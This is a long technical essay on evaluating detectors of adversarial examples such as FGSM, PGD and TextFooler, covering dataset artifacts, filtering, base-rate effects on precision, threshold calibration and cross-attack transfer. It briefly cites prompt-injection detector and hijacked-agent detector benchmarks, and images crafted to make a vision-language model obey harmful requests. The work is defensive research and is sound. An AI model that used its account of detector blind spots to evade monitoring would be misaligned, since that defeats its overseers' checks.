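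They also used each image only once, choosing at random whether to attack it or leave it clean, so a random split of the data can't separate an original from its attacked version. However, the two classes then contain different pictures, and chance balances their content only approximately. The assignment was also not completely random, because images that the classifier got wrong from the start, or on which the attack failed, always went into the clean class.

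### Clipping, rounding and file formats

Each pair should differ only in the attack, but the software that makes and saves the images can add other differences, and a detector may learn those instead.

Rounding is easy to overlook. Image files store whole numbers, but an attack usually returns real numbers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) uses "discretization error" for the largest change from converting the adversarial image back to whole numbers. At ε = 0.03, FGSM changes a pixel by 7.65 steps on the 8-bit scale, so a pixel with the value 100 becomes 107.65 or 92.35. A detector could identify nearly every attacked image by looking for fractions, but it would then fail on adversarial images saved as ordinary files.

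If the original pixel value is 100, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 108 or 92, so the real ε becomes 8/255, slightly above the intended limit. Cutting off the fraction gives 107 or 92, a change of 7 steps up or 8 down. If FGSM moves about half the pixels in each direction, this makes the attacked image half a step darker on average, which is another clue unrelated to the attack. Choosing ε as a whole number of steps avoids both problems. Steinberg and Munro used exactly three steps, then clipped the images and converted them to 256 levels.

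Harder and colleagues used ε = 0.03 and do not mention rounding, so their FGSM images may have contained fractional pixel values. These probably do not explain the detector's 98.1% score on FGSM. A detector that relied on fractional values should also have scored well on DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which produce them too, but the same type of detector scored below 60% on both.

Clipping leaves a different kind of trace. FGSM turns the uniform white of an overexposed sky into a mixture of two values, just as it turns part of an MNIST digit's black background grey. A real attacker's image would contain the same pattern, so a detector can legitimately use it, though it might not help against attacks that change fewer pixels. But if the developer forgets to clip, the attacked images contain values below 0 or above 255, which an 8-bit image file cannot store.

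File formats can produce even stronger clues, as research on detecting AI-generated images has found in several cases. *AEROBLADE* (2024) re-examines a detector whose training data came from real images saved as JPEG files, which discard some detail, and generated images saved as PNG files, which keep everything. When the researchers converted data from generated images to JPEG, the detector labelled it real.

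*Fake or JPEG?* (2024) tests for the same fault more carefully. When the researchers compressed generated images, even at the high quality setting of 95, detectors became much worse at recognising them. This alone didn't prove that the detectors had learned the file format, because compression might also have erased the traces of generation. The researchers therefore compressed real photographs that had been in PNG format. The detectors became better at recognising these as real, which loss of traces can't explain.

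An adversarial dataset can have the same fault if the originals are JPEG photographs and the program saves the attacked versions as PNG files. The remedy is to process both members of each pair in the same way. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tests this remedy on generated images. One detector's ROC-AUC had appeared to improve by 0.022 under heavy compression. Re-encoding both classes at quality 95 reduced the improvement to 0.011, and nearly all of that came from one image generator. Giving both classes the same format removed only part of the false effect.

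Saving an image can also undo an attack, so the check for success should come after saving. Nguyen and colleagues saved each attacked image as a JPEG at quality 100, loaded it again and kept it only if the classifier was still wrong. They don't describe this step for the originals, and if the originals skipped it, the compression itself could leave a difference between the classes. At lower quality, few attacks would have passed. Of the 451 FGSM images in their database for one network, ResNet-18, only 109 were still misclassified after compression at quality 80.

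## What the filtering leaves out

A matched-pair dataset contains only images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. It leaves out failed attacks and clean images that the classifier misclassifies, and it makes attacks as common as clean images, which they rarely are in real use. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) observed in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that detection papers rarely discuss in detail how to build such a dataset, and that practice varies. Their benchmark covers text, and its attacks swap words instead of using FGSM, but building it involves the same choice of which inputs to keep.

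### Two arrangements of the data

Yoo and colleagues describe two arrangements, one that takes the clean texts and the texts to be attacked from separate samples of the test set, and one that takes both from the same sample. In both, only correctly classified texts are attacked and only successful attacks are kept, but every clean text in the sample is kept, including those the classifier gets wrong. The same-sample arrangement therefore contains matched pairs plus the misclassified texts and the originals of failed attacks.

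Researchers can choose the ratio of clean to adversarial texts when they use separate samples, and Yoo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers. With a single sample, the ratio depends on the classifier's accuracy and the attack's success rate. If the classifier gets 92 of 100 reviews right and the attack succeeds on 11% of those, the set has 100 clean reviews and about ten adversarial ones.

The table shows how the team's own detector scored against attacks on BERT, a widely used language model. The F1 score combines the true-positive rate with precision (the share of alarms that are real) and is high only if both are high. The threshold allows 10% false positives.

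| Texts and attack | Attack success | ROC-AUC, separate | ROC-AUC, same | F1, separate | F1, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 99% | 97.7 | 97.7 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Film reviews, BAE | 64% | 96.9 | 96.8 | 92.1 | 89.0 |
| Film reviews, strict TextFooler | 11% | 98.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 73.7 |
| News, BAE | 14% | 96.9 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 69.9 |
| News, strict TextFooler | 5% | 97.5 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 47.4 |

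ROC-AUC changes by at most one point, but F1 falls by half in the last row. The same detector is now tested on many more clean texts per attack, and it wrongly flags a tenth of them. Judging from the F1 scores, precision for the strict attack on film reviews fell from about 91% to 59%.

The steady ROC-AUC doesn't prove that the arrangement is harmless for every detector, because this detector learns only from clean texts. A detector trained on attacked examples could pick up a difference in content between the clean and adversarial halves of its training set.

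The strict version of TextFooler accepts a change only if the new text is extremely close in meaning to the old one. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, it succeeded on about 80 of 1,700 texts, and Yoo and colleagues left it out of their experiments on that set. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well detectors catch the subtlest attack on short texts. Eighty examples would have given only a rough estimate, since a detection rate of 90% would have had a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

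Those 80 sentences are also unusual because a tiny change was enough to flip their labels. As with FGSM at a small ε, the clean half of a matched-pair set would then consist of inputs whose labels flip easily. A detector that reacts to the classifier's uncertainty may flag these more often than ordinary inputs, which would make the measured false-positive rate too high, whereas leaving out misclassified images tends to make it too low.

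### Clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong

As Feinman and colleagues noted, an attacker has no reason to alter an image that the classifier already gets wrong. There is also a good argument that flagging such an image isn't a mistake, since an operator would usually prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. *AdvCheck* (2023) treats flagging these images as a goal and measures how often a detector of adversarial examples also catches naturally misclassified inputs.

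An operator can't remove these images from real traffic, because nobody knows the true labels in advance. If the images resemble attacks, a test without them understates the number of alarms.

Results in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) suggest that a detector is more likely to flag a clean image if the classifier gets it wrong. The paper's detector looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers, and its developers fitted it using only clean images. The CIFAR-10 classifier it protected was right about 92.49% of clean images. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, 88.71% of clean images were both classified correctly and let through. The detector therefore flagged theother 3.78 percentage points, or 4.1% of the correctly classified images. If it flagged exactly 5% of all clean images, the remaining 1.22 points came from the 7.51% that the classifier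 got wrong, which means it flagged about 16% of those, four times the rate for correctly classified images.

Because the classifier is so accurate, including misclassified images raises the overall false-positive rate only from 4.1% to 5%. If the same two rates applied to a classifier with 70% accuracy, the overall false-positive rate would be 7.7%, nearly twice the rate measured on correctly classified images alone.

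The same clean inputs can also set off false alarms repeatedly. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector for physics data that was trained ten times. More clean events set off false alarms in two, three or four of the ten runs than chance would predict. Some clean inputs evidently look like attacks to this kind of detector, so a filter that happens to remove them makes the task easier.

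### Failed attacks

Leaving out failed attacks is common. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) calculates detection rates over successful attacks only, and the evaluation framework *MEAD* (2022) discards any perturbed input that doesn't fool the classifier. The main justification, given in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), is that a failed attack does no damage and so doesn't have to be detected.

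The justification for filtering out failed images is strongest when the attacker has the classifier's weights. Such an attacker can run FGSM privately, check the results and send only the images that work, so the operator would never see a failure. An attacker without the weights can't check this way, so the operator may also receive images that fail. When Kurakin and colleagues tried FGSM images on networks other than the one they were made for, roughly half failed.

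Attackers who can only query a model may make far more failed attempts. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, TextFooler averaged 558 queries per film review against BERT, and another attack, PWWS, averaged 1,681. The filtered dataset keeps at most one text from each search. Suppose a detector flags 20% of the failed attempts and 5% of ordinary texts. A search of 558 queries would set off about 112 alarms, compared with about 28 for an ordinary customer who sent as many texts. Those extra alarms would reveal the attacker even if the detector missed the final text.

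Yoo and colleagues gave another reason to care about failed attacks, which is that a company collecting reviews to learn what customers think doesn't want an attacker's texts in its data, even if the classifier labels them correctly. When they added failed attacks to the test, ROC-AUC changed little for the two attacks that usually succeed but dropped sharply for BAE and the strict TextFooler. They warned against concluding that those two are especially good at evading detection, because some failed attempts are almost identical to clean text.

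Failed FGSM attacks are different because their perturbations are as large as those of successful ones. In Yun and colleagues' results at ε = 8/255, the classifier still got 25.75% of the attacked images right. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged 84.84% of all attacked images, and 90.80% were either flagged or classified correctly. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 88% of the images the classifier got wrong and 77% of those it got right. It was not trained to treat failed attacks as adversarial but flagged most of them anyway, so it reacts mainly to the perturbation itself.

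Failed attacks can count in a system's favor without the detector having to catch them. The 2019 capsule paper proposes the "undetected rate," the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and escape detection. In Yun's FGSM test it is 9.2%. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues for the same definition of a successful attack, and points out that an ordinary ROC curve gives a system no credit for attacks its classifier resists. Discarding failed attacks has the same drawback, because a classifier that resists 99% of attacks can get the same detection score as one that resists none.

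### The rarity of attacks

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. In a test where half the inputs are attacks, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack, only about 1.9% of its alarms are correct, because false alarms far outnumber real ones.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula, where π is the share of inputs that are attacks (or, in its case, generated images):

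$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

With the true-positive rate (TPR) fixed at 95%, precision depends on the false-positive rate (FPR) and π as follows:

| False-positive rate | Half are attacks | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 67.9% | 16.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 90.6% | 48.7% |

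Balanced tests are statistically sound because the true-positive and false-positive rates don't depend on how common attacks are, so anyone can measure them on a balanced set and apply the formula afterwards. A test set with realistic proportions would contain very few attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches. Its earlier version discarded attacks until they were as rare as intended. Keeping all the attacks and reweighting them gave a much narrower margin of error. For one detector at a 2% attack rate, the earlier margin was 2.46 times as wide.

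Publishing only the balanced result can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. In the same study, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, or about twelve false alarms for each attack it caught. At one attack in 1,000 runs, its precision was 0.4%. The kind of harmless run in the test mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, because several detectors flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones. Misclassified clean images could serve as the difficult harmless cases in an FGSM test.

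Other recent studies found similar drops in precision for different kinds of detector. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. One detector's precision fell from 89.3% with nine harmless inputs per attack to 43.1% with 99 and 7.0% with 999. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a combination of detectors had 9.4 times the false-positive rate of a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 12.8% of the combination's alarms would be correct, compared with 56.5% of the single detector's.

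For FGSM itself, Yun and colleagues calculated how the best threshold changes with the attack rate. They counted a clean image as handled correctly if the detector let it through and the classifier labeled it correctly, and an attacked image as handled correctly if the detector flagged it or the classifier labeled it correctly. The last two columns give the share of all images handled correctly.

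| False-positive rate | FGSM images flagged | Attacks are 0.1% of inputs | Attacks are 50% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 91.75% | 81.60% |
| 5% | 86.79% | 88.53% | 90.04% |
| 10% | 95.42% | 84.61% | 90.93% |

The 10% threshold is the best of the three in a balanced test and the worst when attacks are rare. When 0.1% of inputs are attacks, the classifier would handle about 92.4% of images correctly without a detector, slightly more than with any of these thresholds. The strictest threshold starts to do better than no detector when attacks make up about 1.6% of inputs. This calculation treats refusing a clean image as being as bad as letting an attack succeed. An operator who fears attacks more would want the detector at lower attack rates.

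*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that many false alarms may be acceptable when each one prompts a phone call to confirm a large bank transfer, but not when each one blocks a routine call. It recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of attack rates, since the true rate is rarely known. It also suggests checking only the most valuable decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of the inputs.

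### Setting the threshold on clean data

Nobody knows in advance what attacks a deployed system will face, which is why *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* uses only clean images to set its threshold. Yun and colleagues give an exact rule for doing so. For a false-positive rate of α, score n clean images that had no part in building the detector, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position

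$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold, rounding k up to a whole number. With 999 images and α = 0.01, k is 990. A new clean image is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th when added to the others, so the chance that it ranks above the 990th is ten in 1,000, or 1%.

The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. A threshold based only on correctly classified images breaks this condition, because real inputs will include some the classifier gets wrong. The calibration set should therefore be unfiltered, even if the training set consists of matched pairs.

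The set of images also has to be large enough. When Yun and colleagues aimed for a rate of 5% using random sets of 100 images, the actual rate varied with a standard deviation of two percentage points. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation was 0.25 percentage points.

A change in the images can raise the false-positive rate much more than a small sample does. Yun's threshold, set to flag 5% of clean images, flagged 35.0% of those with added Gaussian noise and 78.8% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on images with the same defect brought both rates back to about 5%. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a detector that wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of clean fakes in its own test. On a deployment set of 24,404 images, the detector's false-positive rate was 6.7% for images with an estimated JPEG quality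 of 90 or more and 87.2% for those below 50.

Recalibrating a detector's threshold can reveal that the detector is weaker than it seemed. In the *VoteAlign* tests on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the GeoLID detector caught 84.2% of attacks with a threshold chosen on other images, but it also flagged 57.0% of clean images. With a threshold chosen on EuroSAT images, it flagged 0.2% of clean images but caught only 28.7% of attacks. A stronger detector, TTP, caught 99.0% of attacks and flagged 0.05% of clean images with either threshold.

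### Reporting results at a low false-positive rate

Results in the 2021 review show why detection rates should be reported at a fixed false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector caught 53.0% of FGSM images at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and 48.2% of images from a version of PGD that limits the total change. These detection rates are similar, but the false-positive rate was 3.8% in one case and 24.7% in the other.

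Reporting the share of attacks caught at 1% false positives makes results comparable and brings them closer to practical use. The choice of false positive rate can also change the results considerably. Yun's detector caught 86.8% of FGSM images at 5% but only 57.7% at 1%. Yoo and colleagues used 10%, and said the field should adopt a stricter standard as it develops. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct at a 10% false positive rate.

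In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) test a detector that analyses how activity flows through a classifier. It caught 91.0% of FGSM images at a 1% false-positive rate, with a ROC-AUC of 99.45%. But the test had only 200 clean images, so the 1% threshold depends on two of them, and the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 clean images. The attacks were also strong, with an ε of up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, around ten times the usual ε for CIFAR-10.

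### Separate results for each group

A developer who trains a detector on matched pairs can still test it on every image and report the share flagged in each of four groups: clean images the classifier gets right, clean images it gets wrong, successful attacks and failed attacks. Readers can then calculate the result for any mixture of these groups. The table shows such results for Yun's detector on FGSM at the 5% threshold, calculated from the rates above. The filtered row is approximate because its attacked images include some that the classifier got wrong even before the attack.

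| Images counted | Clean flagged | Attacked flagged | Precision, balanced | Precision, 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right on clean, wrong on attacked | 4.1% | 87.6% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| All images | 5.0% | 84.8% | 94.4% | 1.7% |

Filtering raises this detector's precision in a balanced test by about one percentage point, while the rarity of attacks cuts precision by a factor of about fifty. Filtering would matter more for a detector that reacts to the classifier's mistakes instead of the perturbation, such as Osakabe and colleagues' detector, which uses disagreement between two classifiers.

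## Training on one attack and testing on others

A detector trained on FGSM images may later face other attacks. To measure how well the training carries over, researchers train a detector on one attack and test it on others without retraining. On ImageNet, Metzen's 2017 detector generalized well from FGSM to BIM but poorly to attacks that limit the L2 norm. Newer tests cover more detectors and attacks, and their results range from almost no drop in performance to scores far worse than guessing.

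### FeatureLens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, describe a detector that makes no use of the protected classifier. It reduces each picture to 51 numbers:

- nine describe the picture's frequencies, such as how much of its energy lies in coarse, medium and fine detail
- 39 describe how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and in which directions (these are gradients across the picture, not the loss gradients that FGSM uses)
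- two describe edges and texture
- one measures how far the picture lies from a reference set of normal images

A small model then labels the picture as clean or adversarial. The team tried an SVM, a neural network with two hidden layers (an MLP), and XGBoost with 100 small decision trees. They used 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images per attack and trained on 60% of them. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures.

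They compared FeatureLens with two methods that do use the classifier. Attack as Detection (AaD) measures how much effort it takes to attack the picture again, and HSGL compares the patterns of active and inactive units in the network. The table gives accuracy for detectors trained on FGSM:

| Detector | Tested on FGSM | Average over the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens, SVM | 97.80% | 97.58% |
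| FeatureLens, MLP | 99.60% | 93.15% |
| FeatureLens, XGBoost | 99.75% | 92.43% |
| AaD | 91.75% | 84.02% |
| HSGL | 98.73% | 84.60% |

The averages slightly overstate performance on other attacks, because one of the four tests behind each average is a mixture that includes FGSM images. XGBoost was the best of the five on FGSM but scored seven points lower on the other tests, while the SVM's score barely fell.

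Detectors trained on other attacks also did well on FGSM. The SVM labelled 97.85% of the FGSM test set correctly after training on PGD, 98.25% after training on Carlini and Wagner's attack and 97.40% after training on DAmageNet. After training on Carlini and Wagner's attack, the MLP scored 99.00% on FGSM, AaD scored 83.65% and HSGL scored 84.13%.

Most of XGBoost's drop in accuracy seems to come from its threshold. Its average ROC-AUC on the other tests was 99.41%, so it still ranked nearly all attacked images above clean ones. But it had learned that threshold from FGSM images, and many images from the other attacks scored below it. If the clean images were similar in every test, an accuracy of 92.43% means it missed about 15% of attacked images. A developer could detect many of these by lowering the threshold, and would need only clean images to choose the new one.

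These scores are surprisingly high for such simple measurements. XGBoost reached 99.70% when trained and tested on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which makes very small changes. Liu and colleagues' steganalysis detector used 34,671 numbers per image and got about 90% on that attack, although with different images and settings. One possible explanation is that the clean and attacked pictures were saved or resized differently. This would leave the same trace in every attacked picture, so a detector that relied on it would also score very well on attacks it wasn't trained on. The main text of the paper doesn't describe a check for this, such as passing clean pictures through the attack software with ε set to zero. It also gives no ε for FGSM, and a large ε would make the attack easier to detect.

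Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear classifier can separate clean from adversarial images. For an original image with features φ(x) and an attacked version with features φ(x′), they choose the weights w = φ(x′) − φ(x) and put the boundary halfway between the two. This works for any two different points but gives a different classifier for every pair. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all pairs, and the proof doesn't show that one exists.

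A further test used pictures that attackers had altered to make a vision-language model obey harmful requests. The detector's accuracy was 86.8% at ε = 16/255 and 94.8% at 64/255. The paper mentions both a "pre-trained" detector and a new training split for these pictures, so it is unclear whether the detector had been trained on this attack.

### Eight detectors trained only on FGSM

Long, Lin and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, ran a more demanding test on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained eight detectors on FGSM alone and tested them on five other attacks. They used matched pairs and added noisy copies of the clean images, with noise as strong as the attack, as more harmless examples.

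Their own detector, DSS, repeatedly blanks out a few pixel values, fills the gaps with an image-repair network and measures how much the pixels and the classifier's outputs change. Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for a simplified copy, such as one with fewer brightness levels. JTLA combines statistical tests across layers, LiBRe measures uncertainty with a Bayesian neural network, and EPS uses an image-generating diffusion model.

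The table gives ROC-AUC in percent. The first column of scores is for detectors trained on PGD, included for comparison. Square is a black-box attack that uses random search and thousands of queries, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

| Detector | PGD, trained on PGD | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 97.7 | 94.3 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 84.6 | 95.7 |
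| DSS | 99.4 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 75.3 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| LID | 94.8 | 82.7 | 87.6 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| JTLA | 57.3 | 47.8 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 94.8 | 52.2 |
| LiBRe | 63.2 | 48.0 | 81.5 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| EPS | 76.2 | 76.3 | 90.4 | 41.6 | 51.2 | 83.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 29.8 | 89.3 | 76.1 | 71.5 | 29.5 |
| Density and uncertainty | 97.9 | 2.7 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 7.0 |

The 2.7% in the last row is the same kind of reversal that Ma and colleagues found with BIM. Feinman's measurements differed between PGD examples and non-adversarial inputs, but training on FGSM had led the detector to interpret the difference in reverse.

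EPS shows an even clearer reversal. It scored 58.4% on DeepFool after training on DeepFool and 41.6% after training on FGSM, which add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if the detector relied on a single number and training only determined whether high or low values were flagged as adversarial.

The Mahalanobis result contradicts an earlier one. Lee and colleagues trained that detector on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, and it scored 98.9% on BIM, which is very similar to PGD. The two groups used different networks, and their noisy images and attack strengths may also have differed. A detector that transfers well in one experiment may therefore not do so in another.

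### Why transfer is uneven

An attack leaves traces in the pixels and changes the classifier's response, and these two effects can vary independently. FGSM leaves a strong pixel trace. PGD leaves a less regular one, but its repeated steps can push an image much further into the wrong class. DeepFool's images have a faint trace and lie close to the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack also searches for a small change.

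A detector that measures the classifier's uncertainty can therefore work on DeepFool after being trained on FGSM, since both attacks often leave the classifier unsure. It fails on PGD if PGD makes the classifier more certain of its wrong answer than it usually is of a right one. The last row of the table fits this pattern, with 85.1% on DeepFool and 2.7% on PGD.

A detector that relies on pixel traces has the opposite weakness. Long and colleagues trained DSS on FGSM and tested its two halves separately. The half that tracks pixels scored 79.6% on PGD but only 54.6% on DeepFool, while the half that tracks the classifier's outputs scored 95.6% on PGD and 88.5% on DeepFool. The pixel half still scored 80.2% on Carlini and Wagner's attack, so it does not always fail when the perturbation is small.

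Using both halves lowered the average over the five attacks from 91.1% to 88.6%. Pixel measurements work especially well on FGSM, so a detector trained on FGSM gives them a lot of weight, which causes errors on DeepFool. A developer who selects features by their scores on FGSM would probably also rely too much on pixel measurements.

Feature squeezing had the best average of the seven detectors compared with DSS, also 91.1%, although it scored only 79.6% when trained and tested on FGSM. It works because simplifying an attacked picture often changes the classifier's answer. Many kinds of attack have this effect, always in the same direction, so a reversal is less likely.

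### NeuroTrace and the effect of a large epsilon

The NeuroTrace detector by Ben Hmida and Khan uses only the classifier's internal activity. As an image passes through the network, NeuroTrace builds a graph with a node for each active channel or neuron. Each node stores the average of its activations, their overall size and the share that are zero, and edges carry values based on the network's weights. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ResNet-20 classifier, the graph has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges. A graph neural network then combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours and labels the whole graph.

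For each attack, Ben Hmida and Khan trained a detector on 800 clean and 800 adversarial graphs and tested it on 200 of each. They then trained a single detector on a mixture of all six attacks. The table gives accuracy:

| Attack | Access to the classifier's weights | Trained on this attack | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | yes | 96.75% | 99.75% |
| PGD | yes | 97.75% | 99.75% |
| APGD | yes | 97.50% | 99.75% |
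| Square | no | 98.00% | 99.75% |
| SPSA | no | 98.50% | 100% |
| SIA | no | 99.00% | 100% |

In a separate test, a detector trained on the three white-box attacks scored 98.33% on each of the three black-box ones. A detector trained on the black-box attacks scored 100% on FGSM and APGD and 96.67% on PGD.

The percentages in this transfer test are consistent with a test set of 30 clean and 30 adversarial graphs. If that is the size, 98.33% means one false alarm and 96.67% means two missed attacks. A detector that caught all 30 FGSM images could still have a true detection rate as low as about 88%. The white-box training set also included PGD and APGD, so the test doesn't show how well a detector trained only on FGSM would do.

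The size of the perturbations also made the task easier, since larger perturbations are usually easier to detect. Ben Hmida and Khan describe their ε of up to 0.3 as a strong setting meant to stress the detector, but at 0.3, FGSM moves a pixel by about 76 steps on the 8-bit scale, which produces heavy, visible noise on a 32-by-32-pixel image.

A large ε can also make transfer look better. If every attack badly damages the image, a detector can succeed on all of them by recognising the damage. Testing the detector on clean images with random noise of the same size added would check for this, as would comparing it with a simple noise detector. The published work compares it only with another graph method.

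NeuroTrace is also slow. The paper estimates 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in one place but measures 16 to 21 seconds. Ben Hmida and Khan recommend NeuroTrace mainly for offline work, such as investigating incidents.

### Comparing neighbours in two spaces

The detector by Kaul and colleagues checks for a mismatch between a picture's pixels and the classifier's activations for that picture. It first rounds each pixel value to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then finds the picture's nearest neighbours among these rounded pictures and among the classifier's activations. An SVM classifies the picture as adversarial or not using six numbers that describe how much the two neighbourhoods differ.

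The mismatch may arise because an attacked picture stays close to its original in pixels but moves a long way in the classifier's activations. This is likelier than Kaul and colleagues' explanation that rounding absorbs small perturbations while the activations still move. By their own figures, rounding to four decimal places absorbs changes of at most 0.0018, less than half of one 8-bit step. Their FGSM attacks used far larger perturbations, with ε = 4/255 and 8/255.

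On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was 98.0% for FGSM, 97.8% for PGD and 97.0% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The lowest accuracy, 85.7%, was for Gaussian blur, which changes the pixels and the activations in similar ways. The main results don't separate attacks used in training from new ones, so they show how many kinds of attack can be detected from the six numbers, but not how well a detector trained on some attacks detects others.

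The test counts blur, an 8-degree rotation and five randomly changed pixels as attacks, and the detector scored 95.9% on rotation and 97.0% on the changed pixels. An ordinary camera can produce all three, so many of those detections would be false alarms to an operator looking for attackers.

### Does mixing attacks solve the problem?

The usual remedy is to train on several attacks at once, which works well for the attacks included in training. Gong's detector reached over 99% on both FGSM and JSMA, and NeuroTrace went from 13 errors to one on its 400 FGSM test graphs. Some of NeuroTrace's gain may come from a larger training set rather than the variety of attacks.

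Training on a mix of attacks doesn't help every kind of detector, even against the attacks in the mix. Suppose clean images have an uncertainty of about 5, FGSM images about 8 and PGD images about 2. Logistic regression on uncertainty alone can treat either high or low values as suspicious, but not both. Trained on equal numbers of FGSM and PGD images, it would give uncertainty almost no weight and detect neither attack reliably. A decision tree or neural network could learn to flag both high and low values.

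It is harder to tell whether training on a mixture helps with attacks outside it. Ben Hmida and Khan warn that their six-attack results don't show this, because the detector had seen every attack in the test. Their white-box to black-box test uses new attacks, and the scores are encouraging, but they report no detector trained on FGSM alone for comparison. A proper test would be to train one detector on FGSM and another on the mixture, with the same number of images, and try both on an attack that neither had seen.

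Combining different measurements may matter as much as combining attacks. Long and colleagues added feature squeezing and JTLA to the output half of DSS, still training only on FGSM. The average over the five new attacks rose to 95.5%, and the lowest score was 94.6%. They report only this combination, so part of its success may come from choosing methods that suit these five attacks.

### Detectors that need no adversarial examples

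Another approach, used in the layer-inconsistency detector by Yun and colleagues, is to learn only what clean images look like, so that training doesn't depend on any attack. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, they measured how much the difference between clean images and altered versions grew from one layer to the next. This growth exceeded the normal range at some layer in 3.6% of cases with harmless alterations and 87.5% of cases with attacks. For attacks, the largest increase between consecutive layers made up 70% of the total growth on average.

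A deployed detector has no original for comparison, so it needs an indirect way to find these jumps. Small networks trained on clean images try to reconstruct the activations of several middle layers from those of the last one. With e as the list of reconstruction errors at n layers, ē as their average and H as entropy, the score is

$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = \big(\ln n - H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\big)\,\ln \bar e$$

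The first factor is zero when all the errors are equal and grows as they become concentrated in a few layers. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average but give about 0.78.

A second score, LT, covers the output layer. The detector transforms the image slightly and checks whether the prediction changes a lot relative to the change in the middle layers. It then standardizes both scores using clean images and adds their squares.

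Squaring the scores prevents the kind of reversal that made Feinman's detector fail on PGD. A score three standard deviations below normal adds 9 to the total, as does one three above, so the detector doesn't have to learn from FGSM which direction indicates an attack.

Some other methods that need only clean examples take much more computation. BEYOND, for example, compares augmented copies of an image using a separate pre-trained model, which in one of Yun's comparisons had almost 12 times as many parameters as the protected classifier. LID and several nearest-neighbour methods don't use an extra model, but they need adversarial examples for training.

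A detector can score high on an attack without being trained on any attacks. CIGA, the graph method in the NeuroTrace comparison, learns only from clean inputs and had a detection rate of 99.49% on FGSM, though only 90.09% on PGD. Ben Hmida and Khan list 99.75% for NeuroTrace on FGSM, but that figure matches the one for the detector trained on all six attacks.

Detectors trained only on clean images still depend on an assumption about attacks. Yun's detector relies on the disturbance being concentrated in a few layers, so an attack that spread its effect more evenly could go undetected. The training data for these detectors also contains no examples that distinguish attacks from harmless defects, so they may flag noisy images too. Including noisy images when setting the threshold could reduce these false alarms, but the detector would miss more attacks. FGSM images are still useful as a quick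 test of whether the finished detector works at all.

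## Training against attackers who know the detector

A test on FGSM images measures how often a detector recognises one particular altered version of each original. An attacker who knows about the detector can send any image within ε that fools the classifier. Even if every one of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values had to move by exactly ε, there would be 2³⁰⁷² possible perturbations, and FGSM produces one of them. If f is the classifier and D(x′) = 1 means that the detector flags x′, the two quantities are

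$$\text{static score} = \Pr\big[D(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}})=1\big]$$

$$\text{security} = \Pr\big[D(x')=1 \text{ for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ with } f(x')\neq y\big]$$

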